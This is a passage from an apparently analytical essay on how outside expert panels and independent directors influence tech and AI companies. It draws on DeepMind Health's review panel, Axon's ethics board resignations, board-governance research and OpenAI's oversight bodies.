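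The panel's independence also had limits. When the reviewers proposed that the company start paying them £6,157 a year, they agreed that DeepMind's head of applied AI would make the final decision on new members. They also agreed to give at least five working days' notice before publishing anything except the annual report. Neither term let DeepMind block criticism, but the first would have let it choose less critical reviewers over time.

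In June 2018 the panel raised its most important concern, which was whether Alphabet, the owner of both Google and DeepMind, could order DeepMind Health to break its promises. It urged DeepMind Health to find ways to make those promises survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owner. Five months later, DeepMind announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) that the Streams team was moving to Google. Research Professional News reported that the move would also end the panel. Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* quoted Julia Powles, a New York University researcher and long-standing critic, calling the move "trust demolition". Huppert later wrote that neither Google Health nor DeepMind had used an equivalent panel since.

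The reviewers had identified the danger but could do nothing about it. Huppert explained that because they were free to speak, DeepMind could not tell them about Alphabet matters covered by confidentiality agreements. A director, by contrast, would probably hear about a reorganisation in advance but could not warn the public.

Huppert considered the experiment "a mixed bag". He believed the panel had improved DeepMind Health but had failed to show the public that the company deserved trust. On the first point, he was judging his own work. Journalists were so used to companies editing "independent" reports that they treated the panel's minor criticisms as signs of something much worse. DeepMind Health tried to gain credibility from the panel, and cited the panel's unrestricted access as evidence of the company's openness. This was fair, since the access was real, but readers could not have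 known that it would last only another five months.

### The vote that Axon ignored

Axon's AI ethics board had about a dozen members, including law professors, police officers and community organisers. They knew from the start that they could only advise, but the company followed some of their advice. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members credited the board with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and getting Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media. They also valued being able to tell the public and lawmakers what Axon was considering while there was still time to regulate it.

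Axon asked the board to assess a drone armed with a Taser, which police could use when an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board deliberated for more than a year, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school*. Its chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, said everyone understood why police might want a less lethal weapon they could use from a distance. Police members described people they thought the drone could have saved. Other members feared officers would use force more often, and doubted all of the roughly 18,000 American police agencies would use the drones responsibly. In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial.

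Axon then proposed something much bigger than the trial the board had voted against. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans to install Taser drones and surveillance cameras in schools and public places. The board had never assessed this idea and had spent years warning Axon against constant surveillance. Members had pleaded with the company not to announce it. Friedman said they never got the chance to explain to Smith why they had voted against the smaller trial.

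Nine members resigned on 6 June. One was Miles Brundage, who worked on AI policy at OpenAI at the time. Another was the community organiser Mecole Jordan-McBride, who had voted for the trial, so it was hard to dismiss the resignations as a protest by people who had always opposed the technology. Axon announced the same day that it was halting the project (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*).

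Axon went ahead with its proposal after its experts voted against it, then stopped after most of them resigned, so the resignations probably had an effect that the vote did not. But the company also faced public pressure. The digital rights group EFF (2022) thanked people who had protested on social media as well as the members who resigned, one of whom worked for EFF. Axon might have backed down without the resignations, though perhaps not within four days.

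### What Axon did afterwards

Smith remained interested in Taser drones after the halt. In January 2023 he demonstrated new drone technology at an Axon conference and announced partnerships with drone companies. Axon described Taser drones in schools as "an idea, not a product", and Smith said he was still exploring the idea with teachers and school boards. Later that year, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Axon bought a company that made military drones.

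The former board members could still publish, and they prepared a report with the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University, on why they had opposed the original trial. But they no longer received early news of Axon's plans. The company created another advisory body, now called the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council. Jordan-McBride hoped that its members were "asking the hard questions", which suggests that she could not tell from outside whether they were.

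In December 2025 Axon also returned to facial recognition. An Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado described a trial in Edmonton, Canada, in which police body cameras looked for about 7,000 people on watch lists. Around 50 officers wore the cameras, but they did not learn of matches during their shifts because staff analysed the results later. Friedman objected that Axon had gone ahead without enough public debate or independent testing, and wanted it to publish its own evaluations.

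The trial does not prove that Axon ignored the board's original advice. The board concluded in 2019 that facial recognition was not reliable enough for police cameras, and Smith argued that it had since become much more accurate. Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle could still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Without the evaluations Friedman asked for, outsiders cannot judge whether the technology is now good enough.

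In Smith (2025), *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Axon's chief executive presented the 2019 decision as a reason to trust the company. He wrote that Axon had "a reputation and practice of pausing when appropriate", but did not mention the board whose advice had led to the pause. The experts had real influence for six years, which also gave Axon credibility. By 2025, Axon was using that credibility to defend a trial that the board's former chair opposed.

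Friedman also said that activists had often attacked board members for working with Axon. After the resignations, several people from civil liberties and racial justice groups wrote to tell him that the board had been right both to do the work and to stop. Their reaction suggests that experts can serve on a company's panel without ruining their reputation among the company's critics, if they are willing to leave.

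### How often do directors disagree?

Three panels are too few to show how outside experts usually fare. Economists have studied thousands of company directors, who have votes, but seldom see what happens in the boardroom. An exception is *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013), for which Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach read the minutes of board and committee meetings at 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a substantial stake.

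Boards disagreed with the chief executive on only 2.5% of the issues they discussed, and management presented them with a single option on 99% of issues. But boards also asked for more information or an update on 8% of issues, and took some initiative of their own on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or voted against the chief executive's wishes.

These figures make Kolter's testimony easier to interpret, because a few formal objections and many more requests for information would be ordinary for an active board. The minutes also suggest that an expert can give a board more options. If executives propose only a March launch, for example, a director who understands the tests can suggest limiting that launch to a few hundred customers while testing continues.

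Minutes still leave out a lot. If an executive phones a sceptical director the week before a meeting and changes the proposal, the minutes will record only unanimous agreement. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach could see what directors asked for, but not what the company would have done if the directors had kept quiet. Partly state-owned companies may also run their boards more formally than an AI company does.

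### Who dissents, and what it costs them

China has required listed companies to disclose when independent directors dissent, so researchers there can study votes that are secret in other countries. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, examined votes from 2004 to 2012. They compared directors on the same board who were voting on the same proposals. Comparing different companies would have been misleading, because directors of a badly run company have more to object to. If one director objects to a loan and another approves it, the difference must have something to do with the directors, because the company and the loan are the same for both.

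Directors with more valuable reputations or more of their careers ahead of them were more likely to dissent. Dissenters eventually received more seats on other boards and were less likely to face sanctions from regulators. Jiang and colleagues concluded that dissent improved how companies were run mainly because shareholders, creditors and regulators learned of it and reacted, which means that dissenting could do some good even when the director lost the vote.

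That result is encouraging for well-known researchers on boards, but it depends on votes being disclosed. If Christiano voted against a launch and lost, no regulator or customer would normally find out. OpenAI could get some of the benefit that Jiang and colleagues describe by telling California's attorney general about every divided vote, even if it kept the details from the public.

*Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation*, another study of China, also found that investors valued directors who monitored companies well, but it found that those directors were not rewarded with better careers in the long run, possibly because controlling shareholders often decide who gets a seat and prefer directors who will not trouble them. The two studies measured somewhat different things, but since they disagree, it is risky to assume that a director who objects will benefit. Kolter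 and Christiano have less to fear than most directors, since neither needs more board seats to make a living.

How directors get their seats may also matter. *Courtesy calls for reciprocity* found that Chinese directors appointed before they had completed the official training monitored management weakly, even after they passed the course. This suggests that the problem was gratitude for the seat rather than ignorance. Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna found in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (2016) that Chinese directors tended to dissent when they had less of a relationship to protect, either around the time they left the board or when the chair who had appointed them was leaving.

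Chinese boards differ from OpenAI's in who holds the majority. Glass Lewis' *China's Independent Director System Faces Reforms* notes that independent directors there are usually a minority, so they cannot block a proposal by themselves. Their dissent is mostly a form of protest. The studies show who is willing to object publicly, but they reveal very little about what independent experts would do if they had enough votes to win.

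### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen studied large American companies for *Co-opted Boards* (2014). They used "co-option" to mean the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. This measures timing and is much narrower than Selznick's definition. They reasoned that chief executives usually influence who joins the board, and that new directors may feel loyal to the person who brought them in.

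As that share rose, boards became less likely to replace a chief executive for poor performance. They also paid chief executives more, without tying the pay more closely to results. The number of independent directors who were on the board before the chief executive took office was a better guide to how closely the board monitored management than the total number of independent directors. Coles and colleagues concluded that many directors who count as independent under the usual rules do not act independently.

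OpenAI's 2023 crisis fits this pattern reasonably well. Of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, only Toner had joined after he became chief executive in 2019. But Brockman had also been there before 2019, and he stayed loyal to Altman. A measure based on joining dates can predict how boards behave on average and still be wrong about key directors, as it was here about Toner and Brockman.

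Using the joining date to identify co-opted directors works even less well for Anthropic. Dario Amodei has run the company since it was founded in 2021, so every director the trust elected counts as co-opted, even if the trustees ignored his wishes. Kolter and Christiano would count as well. Researchers want to know who chose a director and why, and the joining date is only a substitute for that.

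Later research supports the original finding for committees too. *The Monitoring Effectiveness of Co-opted Audit Committees* (Cory Cassell and colleagues, 2018) reported that companies were more likely to misstate their accounts when more of the audit committee had joined after the chief executive took office. Audit committees are a useful comparison for the SSC because both check technical work that executives would like to finish quickly.

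Loyal directors may have some advantages. Pandej Chintrakarn and colleagues found in *Do Co-opted Directors Mitigate Managerial Myopia?* (2016) that companies with more loyal directors spent more on research, perhaps because a chief executive who feels secure can plan further ahead. At an AI company, that security could help a cautious chief executive postpone a profitable launch, or help a reckless one ignore warnings. None of these studies could randomly assign directors to companies, and a successful chief executive tends to stay long enough for most of the board to change, so the results may partly reflect the chief executive's success rather than the directors' loyalty.

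### Do professors make a difference?

*Professors in the Boardroom* (2015), by Bill Francis, Iftekhar Hasan and Qiang Wu, examined the 1,500 American companies in a major share index. About 40% had at least one director from academia between 1998 and 2011. Those companies performed better than the others, made better acquisitions and produced more patents. They also paid their chief executives less and were more likely to dismiss them for poor results. Professors without administrative jobs accounted for the better performance, perhaps because they had more time. Kolter heads a university department, so he might not belong to this group.

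The main difficulty is that companies with professors on their boards may differ from other companies to begin with. Imagine an economy with equal numbers of drug companies and shops, in which drug companies always earn 10% on their investment and shops always earn 6%. Professors sit on the boards of 60% of the drug companies and 20% of the shops, and have no effect on returns.

| | Share that are drug companies | Average return |
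|---|---|---|
| Companies with a professor | 75% | 9.0% |
| Companies without one | 33% | 7.3% |

In this example, the companies with professors earn 1.7 percentage points more, even though the professors have no effect. Researchers can correct for this by comparing drug companies only with other drug companies. They cannot correct for differences they have no data on, such as how willing a chief executive is to hear bad news. An open-minded chief executive might both run a company well and invite a professor onto the board.

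The results also mostly concern profit, pay and patents. A safety researcher could do an excellent job at OpenAI and make the company less profitable. In *Professors on the Board* (2017), Charles Cho and colleagues studied social responsibility ratings, which are somewhat closer to the public interest. They found that companies with professors on their boards had better ratings, but only when the professors came from specialised fields such as science, engineering or medicine. These ratings depend partly on what companies disclose about themselves, so they might reward a company for a good report rather than a safe product.

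*The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (2021), by Kaitlin Wowak and colleagues, analysed 4,271 medical product recalls by 92 companies. Companies with women on their boards announced recalls of the most dangerous products 28 days sooner than those without. The study was about gender, not expertise, and companies that appoint women may be more careful for other reasons. But it shows that researchers can link a board's membership to how quickly a company acts on a danger. They could do the same for AI companies if the companies published when they discovered each serious flaw and when they acted on it.

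### Which features went with an effect?

The table compares the three panels with OpenAI's two bodies on the four features most likely to give experts influence, and lists the clearest effect each group had.

| Experts | Binding vote? | Free to publish? | Allies | Did members leave in protest? | Clearest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council | No | Partly; members could share general lessons | Little support among staff | One withdrew | None known |
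| DeepMind Health's reviewers | No | Yes | Had their own lawyers and security testers | No | Security flaws fixed |
| Axon's ethics board | No | Yes | Police and community members who agreed | Nine of 12 resigned | No facial recognition for six years; Taser drone halted |
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | Yes | No | Sutskever and D'Angelo | No | Altman dismissed for five days |
| OpenAI's SSC | Yes, on releases | No | Unknown | No | Some launches delayed, according to Kolter |

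Outside experts had influence without a binding vote. Axon and DeepMind Health both acted on advice they could have ignored, but mostly when they had little to lose or the technology was not yet ready to sell. When Smith badly wanted to build something, an 8 to 4 vote against it had no effect. Experts probably need a binding vote most in the rare cases where the company has a lot to lose by listening, which usually include the launch of a leading AI model.

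Outside experts were free to publish at both DeepMind Health and Axon, and they had an effect at both. Dissent in China also seems to work through publicity. Some of this may be a selection effect, as with professors, because a company that lets its critics publish is probably more willing to listen to them. But publication also helped in a way that goodwill alone could not, because DeepMind Health knew that the reviewers would report a year later on whether it had fixed the problems they found.

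Allies helped most when the company did not expect them to object. Jordan-McBride had supported Axon's trial, and Sutskever was OpenAI's own chief scientist. Support from Nakasone, a retired general, might therefore help Kolter and Christiano more than support from another safety researcher. It would also give them the third vote they probably need.

The threat to leave worked when most of a board carried it out together. Nine resignations seem to have helped stop Axon's drone within days, whereas Google kept its council going after Acquisti withdrew. Two researchers on a committee of five would need others to join them to have the same effect, although Christiano is much better known than most of Axon's board was. The effect was also temporary. Smith was promoting drones again within eight months, and by then the people who had objected most strongly had left the board and could no longer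 vote.

All three companies could also close their panels whenever they liked. Google closed its panel with a note on its website, and DeepMind Health's panel ended in a reorganisation. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more protection because of the company's agreement with California.
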